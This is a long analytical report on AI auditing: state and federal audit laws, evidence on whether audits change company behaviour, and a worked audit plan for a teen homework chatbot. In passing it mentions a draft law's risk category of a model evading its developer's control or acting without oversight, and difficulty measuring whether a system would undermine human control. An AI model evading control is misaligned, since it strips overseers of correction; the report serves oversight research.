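Rules about auditors can do only so much to broaden an audit's scope. Even a fully independent, highly qualified auditor who is asked whether a developer's cyber controls work will answer only that question. Widening the audit requires some agreement about which harms matter, and the Center for Democracy & Technology observes that there is little agreement about AI's key risks or how they might arise.

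### State laws

Illinois has gone furthest among the American states. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit every year. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, developers must also publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and internal governance, and update it annually. The law also has rules on auditor access, record-keeping and publishing the results.

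Like the third layer of the accord, the Illinois audit therefore covers a developer's safety arrangements, but it is compulsory, recurs every year and must produce something the public can read. A company that builds an app on someone else's model is not a frontier developer, so the Illinois audit would not cover the homework app either.

The other two states, California and Virginia, have begun by addressing the auditors themselves. California passed SB 813, which asks a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for independent verification organisations, the state's term for these auditors. It also passed AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license such organisations, so a licensing bill could come before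 legislators in early 2027.

The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group whose staff advised on or testified about several of these measures, is enthusiastic about them. But setting standards for auditors does not by itself require any company to hire one. California's earlier frontier law, SB 53 of 2025, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any.

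Registration is meant to keep out incompetent firms, but it could also restrict the outsiders who are most willing to study products, depending on what counts as an audit. If the term covered only work done for a client, the California register would work much like a register of accountants. If regulators read it as broadly as Birhane and colleagues do, a journalist or academic who tested a chatbot without the company's permission would also be conducting an audit.

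States have also passed laws about products, but most of these laws don't require auditors. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to publish it. The law could well cover the homework app, since the app acts as a companion. But no outsider has to check whether the procedure works, and a written procedure would not reveal that the app's filter misses a plan spread over several messages.

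### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed a law requiring audits of frontier AI. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap in the absence of federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked over. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a detailed bipartisan discussion draft dated 2 June, proposes that licensed outside organisations audit frontier developers. It has no legal force.

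Under the draft, an auditor would check compliance with the Act's own rules on transparency and auditing, and would assess whether the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. Assessing adequacy is more demanding than confirming that a company follows its own policy, because the auditor could conclude that the policy isn't good enough.

Under the draft's unusual test, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how large and how likely each is. An auditor can gather evidence about whether a filter blocks questions about weapons, but deciding whether faster drug discovery is worth a small chance of a pandemic is a different sort of judgement. There is no obvious reason to leave that decision to a firm that the developer may be paying.

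"Catastrophic risk" has a precise definition in the draft. There must be a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- The model helps someone to develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with assistance that is not publicly available.
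- The model acts without meaningful human oversight, and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude many harms that would be catastrophic in the ordinary sense. If a companion chatbot, working as designed, contributed to the suicides of 60 users, the number of deaths would pass the threshold, but the case would probably not fit any of the three routes. A billion dollars of losses from bad financial advice would probably not fit either, unless the model had defrauded the people it advised.

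The draft also limits which companies would be audited. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A frontier developer must have trained such a model, or begun to, and had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Companies can easily check whether they meet these thresholds, but the thresholds are poor measures of danger. A new laboratory with $2 billion from investors and almost no sales would be exempt, and so would a developer that matched a frontier model's abilities with less computing power.

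The draft has a section on the "federalization" of state laws about developing AI models. If Congress passed something like it, a federal audit might replace an annual audit under Illinois law, and a narrow federal definition of risk would then matter even more.

The federal government also has a scheme for examining models itself. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework under which officials can vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, Newsday (2026) reports. Participation is voluntary, and the vetting focuses on national security. In a September letter to Trump, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition of advocates asked the administration to release the framework and objected to a confidential process. Without the text, outsiders could not tell which risks officials were looking for or what it meant for a model to have been through the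 process.

### What each regime reaches

The table compares what the auditor or assessor must examine under each regime. It leaves out New York City's Local Law 144, which covers a single calculation about hiring tools.

| Regime | Status | Model | Company controls | Product in use | Ecosystem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Law | Only as part of a service | Yes | Yes, for designated services | Partly: risks to elections, health and children, but not labour or resources |
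| AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, with phased dates | Only as part of a system | Yes, usually by self-assessment | Mostly before sale | No |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Voluntary way of meeting the law | Yes, by outside evaluators | Mainly by the developer itself | Only through the developer's own monitoring | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Through the controls on it | Yes | Not specifically | No |
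| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Through the safety framework | Yes | Not specifically | No |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft | Not law | Through the safeguards on it | Yes | Not specifically | No |

Company controls are the most widely covered target. This choice is practical for regulators because they can require a company to have a risk process without first deciding how a model should behave, and the requirement still makes sense when the model changes.

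Coverage is weakest for products in use. Only the DSA audits start from a service that people already use, and they apply only to very large ones. The developer of the homework app's model could fall under several of these regimes at once, with one auditor testing whether the model helps with weapons and another reading the developer's safety framework. No rule in the table would require an auditor to ask the app company about the late-night notifications, or to find out why nobody reads the reports of distress. The company could still face action under consumer protection law or in the courts, but probably only after a pupil had come to harm.

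Even the DSA covers only part of the ecosystem. A platform's auditor has to consider effects on elections and children, but doesn't have to check what the company pays its data labellers or how much water its data centres use. Other laws cover wages and water, and the inspectors who already enforce them may do so better than an AI auditor would. An audit under any of these regimes would still miss cases where every employer's software rejects the same applicant, because it covers one company at a time.

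## Does an audit's scope affect whether anything changes afterwards?

A law can make an auditor look at the right things, but somebody still has to act on the findings. The evidence on when people act on them comes mostly from individual cases, and from two reviews that looked for the consequences of many audits.

### Consequences by type of audit and auditor

Birhane and colleagues looked for signs that audits had changed a system, the organisation behind it or the rules around it. Their criteria were deliberately broad, so even media coverage of an overlooked harm could count. They still found that the effects of academic audits were often unclear.

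Academics who audited products and models seldom demanded concrete change, because they mainly wanted to publish a paper. Those who did tended to name a company publicly and attract journalists, activists or regulators. A few prominent data audits led to the withdrawal of a dataset. For ecosystem audits, Birhane and colleagues describe demands for new policies, for example on police facial recognition, but don't identify any change that followed. This doesn't show that ecosystem audits achieve less, because new policies take longer than software updates and are harder to trace to one audit.

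The abstracts seem to suggest the opposite, but they are weak evidence because they describe what their authors hoped for, usually before anyone could have responded. The word "accountability" appears in 33.3% of ecosystem abstracts, compared with 14% for products and models and 9% for data audits. But that 33.3% is only five of 15 abstracts, and if three of the five had used another word, the share would have been about the same as for products. The word also appears in 28% of the abstracts of commentary papers, which don't audit anything.

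The differences between kinds of auditor look larger.

| Auditor | What tended to follow | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | Often unclear | A study of instant-loan apps may have contributed to Google's limits on the personal data such apps can collect |
| Journalists | The most consequential results of any group | After investigations by ProPublica and The Markup, a US government settlement required Facebook to stop using an audience tool for housing advertisements |
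| Civil society groups | Often significant, through the courts | The American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against welfare cuts that an algorithm had set for disabled people in Idaho |
| Consultancies | Mostly unclear or unstated | HireVue dropped facial analysis from its hiring software after an audit, but only after a formal complaint to a regulator |
| Government | Fines and standards | The UK's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data |

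This comparison isn't quite fair to academics, because Birhane and colleagues included many academic papers that hardly anyone remembers but chose prominent organisations from the other groups. A fair sample of journalism would also include newspaper investigations that nobody acted on.

They conclude that the type of auditor and the timing matter less than choices such as the audit's goal, its target and how its findings are communicated. They want auditors to look beyond products, but also find that specific audits have more impact. They contrast *Gender Shades*, which named its targets and what they should fix, with ORCAA's audit of HireVue, which critics found too general to support any particular demand. But HireVue also controlled the publication of its audit, so the comparison can't show how much specificity mattered.

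### A narrow audit that companies acted on

In *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested whether software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii could tell men from women in photographs of members of parliament. They compared errors by sex and skin type and found that the software did worst on darker-skinned women.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women.

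| Company | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Their overall error rates fell by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points, and the largest improvement was for the group the audit had highlighted. This is strong evidence that a company can respond quickly when an auditor names it and identifies a fault its engineers can fix.

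"Actionable Auditing" is weaker evidence that the first audit caused the whole improvement. The first audit did not cover Amazon or Kairos, so they may have been improving too. The second test used the same photographs, and the named companies might have improved more on those than on other faces. Buolamwini was also measuring the success of her own earlier audit.

The audit's scope also limited what it could change. A company could fix the errors without anyone deciding whether the police should use face-analysis software at all. Companies can exploit such a limit. *Outsider Oversight* gives the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claimed perfect accuracy across all demographic groups on a civil liberties group's test while facing legal action over how it had collected images of people's faces.

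### A dataset that its makers withdrew

In 2020, the makers of 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset for computer vision research, withdrew it after an audit by Birhane and Prabhu. Microsoft discontinued a dataset of "celebrity" faces after an investigation by the *Financial Times*. As with LAION, the owners could act without anyone else's agreement and lost little revenue by withdrawing a free dataset.

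But withdrawing a dataset doesn't delete the copies that other people have downloaded, or change models already trained on it. An auditor who wanted to address those copies and models would need a wider scope, and would first have to find out which developers had used the data. Each of those developers would then have to agree to retrain a model, which costs far more than withdrawing a dataset.

### The challenge to England's A-level algorithm

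When Covid-19 stopped A-level exams in 2020, the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust teachers' predicted grades. Monckton Chambers' *Challenge to Ofqual’s exam algorithm* (2020), an account by barristers on the students' side, explains that the algorithm brought grades into line with each school's past results. High-achieving students at schools with no history of high grades could therefore get lower grades than they deserved. Groups of five or fewer students kept their teachers' predictions, which helped private schools.

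Foxglove, a British non-profit that campaigns and takes legal action over technology, supported a challenge by Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old student. It announced the threat of legal action on 12 August in a press release that Statewatch (2020) republished. The results came out the next day, and FE Week reported that the process had lowered 39.1% of grades. On 17 August, the government and Ofqual agreed to give students the higher of their predicted and calculated grades.

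This was more a legal challenge than a technical test, though Birhane and colleagues include such work in their review. Parfitt-Ford's lawyers argued that the algorithm exceeded Ofqual's legal powers, treated students irrationally and broke data protection rules. A more accurate algorithm wouldn't have answered all of these objections. Because the lawyers questioned whether students should be graded this way at all, they could demand that the government stop using the calculated grades.

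Birhane and colleagues list the reversal among Foxglove's achievements, but others were pressing for it too. Foxglove's *We put a stop to the A Level grading algorithm!* credits mass petitions and "national disgust" as well as the legal threat. More than 250,000 people had signed Parfitt-Ford's petition. The equality regulator had warned that it might intervene, and another group was preparing its own legal challenge. According to Schools Week, Scotland had already returned to teachers' grades, and an association of school leaders had stopped supporting adjustments to them. The government gave way before any court ruled, so nobody can say how much the legal arguments contributed.

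### How AI companies respond to outside evaluations

The largest study of what happens after audits of advanced AI is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026, and then narrowed down the findings:

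1. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.
2. Of these, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.
3. Of the 211, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.
4. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

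To count, a company's response had to be a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly linked to the finding. Only 25 findings received such a response. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% doesn't measure how many problems companies ignored. A developer might fix a weakness quietly because announcing it could help attackers, or fix it in the next model without crediting the evaluator. Companies also had only a few months to respond to the newest reports. A correction like the one Anthropic made to its sabotage report is not the kind of mitigation the study describes.

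However, a customer or regulator can't rely on a repair that nobody has announced. The study therefore shows that outsiders usually can't confirm whether an evaluation made a model safer. It can't show whether a broader audit would have done better, because it selected findings using the developers' own safety frameworks, which would mostly exclude findings about sleep, schoolwork or data labellers' pay.

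### What else could explain the difference?

Publicity helped in the A-level case, where thousands of families learned of the problem on the same morning. The evaluations in the Belfer study were public too, but publication alone was not enough to create that kind of pressure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the public may learn only that a review took place, because an exit clause in an evaluator's agreement can let a developer keep adverse findings private.

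Legal powers can make a company respond even when the public has lost interest. The fine for TikTok, the Idaho injunction and the Facebook settlement all depended on them. Under the Facebook settlement, a consultancy also served as an independent reviewer. Such follow-up matters because repeated audits had shown that Facebook's job and housing advertisements still discriminated after the company had promised to stop. But a legal duty to commission an audit is much weaker than a power to order a repair. Few employers visibly comply with New York City's hiring law, which shows that even this duty needs enforcement.

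An auditor's independence affects which problems an audit reveals. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 developers' reports on their models and found that 68% were internal. Some of the outside evaluators received money from the developers they helped to assess, which may make it harder for them to complain publicly when a developer doesn't act on their findings.

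Finally, somebody has to be able to act on the findings. Ministers could quickly abandon the grading algorithm, but no single employer can solve the problem of applicants being rejected by every company's software. Being able to act isn't enough, though. The developers in the Belfer study could presumably have responded to most of the findings about their own models, but they also needed a reason to respond and to say publicly that they had.

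### Are audits the right tool?

*Outsider Oversight*, by Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho, argues that requiring more audits is unlikely to produce accountability without attention to how the whole audit system works. Drawing on evidence from finance, food safety, environmental protection and other fields, it identifies five things to get right: the audit's target and scope, the auditor's independence, access to information, professional standards and what happens after the audit.

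Some of this evidence is strong. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid by a central fund rather than by the firms they inspected. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before. The paper also describes a useful incentive to fix problems once they are found. The American body that oversees financial auditors keeps certain defects in an audit firm's work confidential if the firm fixes them within 12 months.

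Much of this research measures whether the audits were accurate, but an accurate audit doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. The five factors may also depend on one another. The paper suggests, for instance, that access may help only if the auditor is independent.

*Outsider Oversight* recommends giving audits a precise scope. An auditor who asks "Is there bias?" may produce a report that nobody can enforce, while one who asks whether an advertising platform breaks a particular rule in housing law can reach a usable answer. A precise audit can still look beyond the model, since discrimination in housing advertisements is a harm that arises from a product in use.

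Goodman and Trehu (2022), in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, warn that a bad audit can be worse than none. "Audit-washing" means using an inadequate or poorly defined audit to make a harmful practice look acceptable. A company can do this by choosing what the audit covers. According to *Outsider Oversight*, the HireVue audit reviewed documents about only one of the company's assessments and did not independently test its data or models. Critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results.

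The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is critical of the technology industry, argues that audits can distract governments from stronger measures. Companies can treat a required audit as a routine business expense, while researchers and affected communities with far fewer resources have to find the harm. An audit may also assume that the system should exist. AI Now quotes a question from Gansky and McDonald that many audits never address: "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?"

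AI Now doesn't think that broadening audits would solve this. It argues that calls for "socio-technical" audits have produced vague standards, and that a duty as broad as the Digital Services Act's lets an auditor concentrate on whatever threatens the company least. It prefers regulators' narrow investigations, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel website Trivago, in which investigators had a clear legal standard and could weigh the algorithm alongside other evidence. It also sees more promise in making companies disclose who makes decisions about their algorithms and how.

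Supporters of audits accept much of this criticism. Goodman and Tréhu still think audits could hold companies to account if governments clarified what an audit is and set adequate standards. Farley and Lansang (2025) want governments to require audits in which professionals, under public oversight, examine data, models and deployment. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, agree that current approaches can be harmful, and warn that industry-led standards lack credibility.

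*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes requiring a company to document the corrections it makes after an audit finding and justify them to the auditor and a supervising body. The auditor would then retest the system where people use it and check that the corrections had not broken something else.

This would address the problem in the Belfer study well, because it would produce a public or at least official record of each repair. It is a weaker answer to AI Now, because retesting can establish that a risk model for child welfare now works as intended, but not whether an agency should use one. Governments can ban some uses and audit others, though, and an audit can provide the evidence for a ban. Birhane and colleagues similarly think that audits are one part of accountability, and that harms such as the concentration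 of corporate power will need other arguments.

### What the evidence says about scope itself

None of this research compares narrow and broad audits of similar systems under similar conditions. *Gender Shades* was narrow and companies responded to it, but many narrow model evaluations received no visible response. The A-level challenge was broad and succeeded, but the public was also furious and the government could give way at once. A regulator could test the effect of scope more directly by randomly assigning narrow or broad audits to comparable companies and checking a year later what each had changed. It would still have to decide how to weigh many small repairs against one abandoned product.

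The cases do support a more limited claim, that scope affects which changes people can demand. If an auditor showed that the homework app's filter misses some plans for self-harm, the company could fix the filter. But if a longer study found that the app makes lonely teenagers lonelier even when the filter works perfectly, the company might have to stop offering the app as a companion, which would cost much more. The company would have a strong reason to dispute that finding, so the broader audit would probably need more legal backing to change anything.

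## What would a fuller audit include, and can it be done?

An auditor would have to look well beyond the homework app's filter to find out whether the app makes lonely teenagers lonelier. The plan below covers the model, the app, both companies, and the schools and families around them. The thresholds are invented because there is no agreed standard for an app like this. A real auditor would have to set them before testing began.

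| | Audit question | Evidence and access | Standard | Suitable auditor | What triggers a new audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does it keep to a right answer when a pupil insists on a wrong one? Does it encourage a lonely user to depend on it? | API access to the exact version the app uses; 300 scripted conversations for each question | Keeps to the right answer in 95% of conversations; points a lonely user towards other people in 95% | A technical testing organisation | A new version of the model |
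| App | Does a pupil in distress reach help? Do notifications keep pupils awake? | Test accounts on the real app; its instructions, filter settings and logs; a trial with pupils whose parents also consent | Offers a helpline in 99% of conversations with signs of self-harm, including signs spread over several messages; notifications cost less than ten minutes' sleep a night | A university team with child psychologists | A change to the instructions, filter, memory or notifications |
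| App company | Who reads the reports of distress, and what do they do next? | The reports, complaints and internal targets; private interviews with staff | A named employee reads every report within a day and records the response | A firm with experience of child protection | A serious incident, a new owner or a new model supplier |
| Developer | Does it allow this use? Does it warn customers before it changes the model? | Contracts, terms of use and records of past changes; interviews with the staff who approve releases | A written position on companion apps for minors; 30 days' notice of changes | Whoever already audits the developer as a whole | A new release procedure, or a change without notice |
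| Ecosystem | Do pupils withdraw from friends and family? Do teachers overlook those who need help? | Workshops and surveys; school records; a comparison with similar pupils who don't use the app | No agreed threshold; the education authority decides in advance how large a difference would make it act | Publicly funded researchers | A new age group, a large rise in users or a new school year |

The wording of the standards matters. If the sleep standard were "no measurable loss", the company could pass by paying for a study too small to detect a loss.

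The app company controls most of the evidence in its own two rows. The developer's evidence is harder to get, because a small customer can't make a large supplier open its records. It would be more practical for the developer's own auditor to answer these questions once for all the companies that rent the model.

Different triggers also require different kinds of repeat audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic in-depth reviews of governance and other things that change slowly, extra reviews after a release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of things that change quickly. A testing organisation could rerun the 600 scripted conversations whenever the model changed. Nobody could repeat a year-long study of schools that often, and most updates wouldn't justify it.

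### Following emotional dependence through the layers

Suppose a 14-year-old starts using the app for algebra in September. By November she talks to it most nights, and by February she has stopped seeing her friends after school. She might have become dependent on the app, or she might have fallen out with her friends and found the app a comfort.

A model tester could write conversations in which a pupil calls the chatbot her only friend, then count how often it suggests talking to someone else. If it rarely did, the developer would have a fault to correct. But the tester would not know whether this girl ever had such a conversation, or whether it affected her. Mökander and colleagues list a related risk, that people overestimate systems that seem human and use them unsafely. This risk depends partly on what the user believes, which a tester can't learn from scripted conversations.

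The app's auditor could run the same conversations through the real app. Suppose the bare model mentions other people in 95% of them but the app in only 60%. The instruction to act like a warm older friend would be a likely cause, and the auditor could ask the company to remove it from a test copy and run the conversations again. Usage logs could show that the girl went from 20 minutes a day to two hours, but not whether those hours replaced time with friends. The notification trial would show how much notifications add to late-night use, but probably not how dependence develops over a school year.

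An auditor might find in the company's records that managers treat minutes per pupil as a measure of success, or that a parent wrote in about the problem and got no reply. Together, these findings would show that the company had a warning and a reason to ignore it, but not how many pupils were affected. The developer's records might show that it never tested the model in conversations lasting weeks, or that its terms forbid companion apps for minors, though neither finding would establish that this app had harmed anyone.

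Only the researchers in the last row would meet the girl's parents and teachers, who could describe how she had changed. To separate the app's effect from other influences, they would need to follow many pupils. Suppose 8% of similar pupils without the app become seriously withdrawn during a school year, and 12% of pupils with it do. The researchers would need about 880 pupils in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With about 130 in each, they could reliably detect only a much larger effect, such as a rise from 8% to 20%.

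Even the large study would have weaknesses. Pupils who choose the app may already be lonelier, and matching them with similar pupils can only partly correct for that. An average could also hide that the app comforts some pupils and isolates others, so the researchers should look for benefits as well as harms. The study would not show which feature caused any harm, so the company would still need the trial and the tests of its instructions to know what to change.

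### A scope statement for the published report

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to have a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They also want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For a first audit of the homework app, without the year-long study, the statement might read:

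> Between 1 February and 31 March, the auditors tested version 4.2 of the app, running on the January version of its language model, for English-speaking users aged 13 to 17. They looked for wrong answers, failures to respond to signs of self-harm, and sleep lost because of notifications. They used 40 test accounts, saw the app's instructions, filter settings and logs, and interviewed six employees. They also studied usage and sleep data from 400 pupils who took part with their parents' consent. They did not have the model's weights or training data. The model's developer answered written questions but refused interviews. The auditors did not examine, and give no opinion on, whether pupils become emotionally dependent on the app over a school year, how it affects teaching, or the labour and resources behind the model. The app company paid a fixed fee and could correct factual errors in the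 draft, but could not change the conclusions. The findings lapse if either company changes the model, instructions, filter, memory or notifications.

The company would be most tempted to leave the second paragraph out of its advertising. A parent who reads "independently audited" will probably assume somebody checked whether the app is good for children. An accurate name for the audit would help. *Null Compliance*, the study of New York's hiring law, uses the term "disparate impact audit" because the law requires a test for one type of bias by race and gender. Similarly, this audit should be called something like "a two-month safety test of version 4.2" rather than a "child safety audit".

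### Who would do each part?

Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, one of the nine industries they compared, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors.

Their scheme leaves out products, but the same division of work could apply to the app. A regulator could write the self-harm test, so that auditors could not compete for clients by offering an easier one. A private firm could then run the test and send the results to the regulator to judge. Wrong answers in algebra do less damage, so a private firm could probably write, run and judge that test under light supervision. The school study involves sensitive information about children, and Stein and colleagues find that public bodies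 are more involved when information is sensitive.

Stein and colleagues compare who does the auditing in each industry, but they did not measure which arrangement works best. They assume that existing arrangements mostly suit the risks involved, which is plausible for aviation but less obvious elsewhere.

By one estimate, public bodies in a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. This is a rough first approximation, partly because an industry's size may not predict how many audits it needs. The estimate is also for developers of advanced models, and many more companies build products on those models. If a regulator had 300 auditors and each full audit of an app took four people six months, it could complete 150 audits a year. That would be plenty for frontier developers but far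 too few for every chatbot that teenagers use.

Private auditors would therefore have to do much of the work, as Stein and colleagues expect whenever many audits are needed. They suggest a pool of firms, each appointed to audits that match its expertise. Demand may also grow quickly. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Yet the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found that existing assurance work was fragmented and largely ad hoc. The European think tank interface wants governments to fund more capacity through grants and competitions, and to consider expanding their own testing institutes.

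More auditors won't help much if they depend on the companies they audit. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors they selected. "Entirely" is too strong, given the work of journalists and academics, but the description fits most audits that need a company's cooperation.

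Disclosure rules can also leave gaps. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. The standard's check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and an evaluation group's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman also points out that the standard can't address an evaluator's fear of not being invited back.

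The university team auditing the homework app could be in that position if it hoped to study the company's next product. Adding past consulting and job offers to the scope statement would take two sentences. The hope of future access is harder to remove unless someone other than the company chooses the next auditor.

### Which tools are missing?

Many of the 390 tools that Ojewale and colleagues catalogued are for setting standards or evaluating systems. Only 45, including hotlines and materials for educating communities, are for discovering harms.

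An auditor of the homework app would therefore find tools most easily for the scripted conversations in the first row. There would be much less help with running workshops for pupils or turning the results into something parents could use. The 35 practitioners in the study often adapted existing tools or built their own, so a new team may spend part of a small budget on software that another team has already written. Ojewale and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, which found that only 7% of audit practitioners used a standardised framework for the whole audit.

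These counts are an incomplete picture of what exists now, because Ojewale and colleagues stopped collecting tools in September 2023, searched mainly in English and found their interviewees mostly through professional contacts in North America and Europe. Newer language models can also do some of the tedious work, such as sorting thousands of complaints. The bigger problem may be access, since no tool can make a company hand over its unread reports.

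### What has to happen after the audit?

An auditor could complete every row of the plan and still change nothing. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers need "a complementary suite of tools" to change how companies behave. Bogen's conditions can be applied to the app:

- Measurement standards. The auditor needs an agreed way to count a failed response to self-harm, or the company will dispute the count.
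- A way to report failed checks to outsiders who need to know. If the filter misses a plan for self-harm, schools that recommend the app should hear about it.
- A duty to fix what the auditor finds. Otherwise the company could publish the failure and carry on.
- A clear division of responsibilities. The two companies have to know which of them must act when the model and the app's instructions both contribute to a fault.

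Only the first of these is mainly a technical problem, and the others need a contract or a law. The first is still hard to solve, since building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend is "notoriously difficult," according to the Center for Democracy & Technology.

CDT also warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It might protect companies by creating what a CDT paper calls "regulatory moats", rules that shield established companies from competition. The cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe for a frontier developer starts at about $300,000. With 5,000 subscribers paying $5 a month, the homework app would earn that much in a year. If every chatbot maker had to pay a similar price, the app company would probably close, and its pupils might move to a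 larger company's chatbot that was no better for them.

### The case against a wide audit

Critics of wide audits can reasonably say that they are shallow, expensive and vague about who is to blame.

Spreading the same number of tests over more harms makes an audit shallower. An auditor who spends 300 test conversations on self-harm has about a 5% chance of missing a fault that appears in 1% of such conversations. If the auditor divides the 300 equally among five harms, only 60 go to self-harm, and the chance of missing the fault rises to about 55%. The wider audit would look more thorough in the report but would be less likely to find the fault most likely to lead to a death.

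Blame is hard to assign because a harm like dependence has several contributors. The app company could blame the model, the model's developer could reply that it never approved a companion for teenagers, and both could blame parents who allowed a phone in the bedroom.

Kim and colleagues offer a partial answer in their prototype for assurance, which includes a matrix of each party's responsibilities at each stage of a system's life and interview questions for checking whether they met them. For the app, the matrix might make the developer responsible for testing long conversations and announcing changes, and the app company responsible for the friendly persona, the notifications and the reports of distress. The auditor could then report that the app company failed in a particular duty, even if nobody could calculate its share of the harm. This works only if the companies accept the division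 or a law imposes it. If an auditor invents the duties afterwards, the companies will dispute them instead of fixing the problem.

### Three ways to keep the work manageable

Several organisations could share the audit. Mökander and colleagues think their three layers of audit give effective assurance only when somebody coordinates them. Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit may focus on one area, so long as audits as a whole cover the rest. Sharing the work lets each auditor examine in depth what they know best, and one test of the model can serve hundreds of apps that use it.

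Under this arrangement, no single organisation gives an overall verdict and answers for it. Problems can also fall between two audits. The model tester might report a mild tendency to encourage dependence and assume that each app will correct it, while the app's auditor assumes that the model has passed. One organisation would have to keep a list of who was checking what, and the auditors would need permission to share confidential findings. Coordination also takes time, and the app may change before the last report arrives.

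A cheaper option is a narrow audit that states what it excluded. NTIA records a suggestion that if AI auditors can be held liable for false assurance, as financial auditors can, their audits should answer questions that are as close to yes-or-no as possible. An auditor could safely sign a statement that the app offered a helpline in 99% of the test conversations, but it would be unwise to accept liability for a statement that the app is good for teenagers.

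Readers of a narrow audit learn nothing about what lies outside its question. An auditor who tests only the helpline won't notice that pupils are losing sleep, and listing the audit's exclusions won't reveal it either. The list protects only readers who see and understand it. A company that writes its own list can also exclude whatever it expects to fail, so a regulator or an independent panel should choose the exclusions. CDT thinks New York's hiring law was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, although weak enforcement and employers' discretion probably also limited its effect.

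The remaining option is to set the scope by the severity of the risk, which puts scarce experts where a mistake would do the most damage. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading developers, takes roughly this view in its report on outside assessments. It says the right mix of assessments depends on how close a model is to a dangerous level of ability, where the company will deploy it and the particular risks involved.

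But somebody has to estimate severity before the audit produces evidence, so harms that nobody has noticed get no attention. Common but moderate harms are also left out. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports CDT's concern that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties.

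Focusing on the most severe risks doesn't guarantee a precise audit either. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI before the science can support it. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't usually make standardised claims about this that an auditor could check. Checking whether the homework app offers a helpline is fairly easy by comparison.

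A harm can also be severe without killing many people at once. For this app, self-harm would come first, because even one pupil's death would be severe. Dependence would come second, because it could affect many pupils for years, and wrong algebra answers would come last. A regulator that counted only catastrophes would leave out all three.

### Starting with a small budget

These approaches can be combined, and some of the wider questions take little time to investigate. If the auditor of the homework app has 60 working days, five would be enough to read a sample of the unread reports of distress and interview whoever should have been reading them. This work is part of a company audit and needs no special software, but the auditor could learn more from it about what is going wrong than from another thousand scripted conversations.

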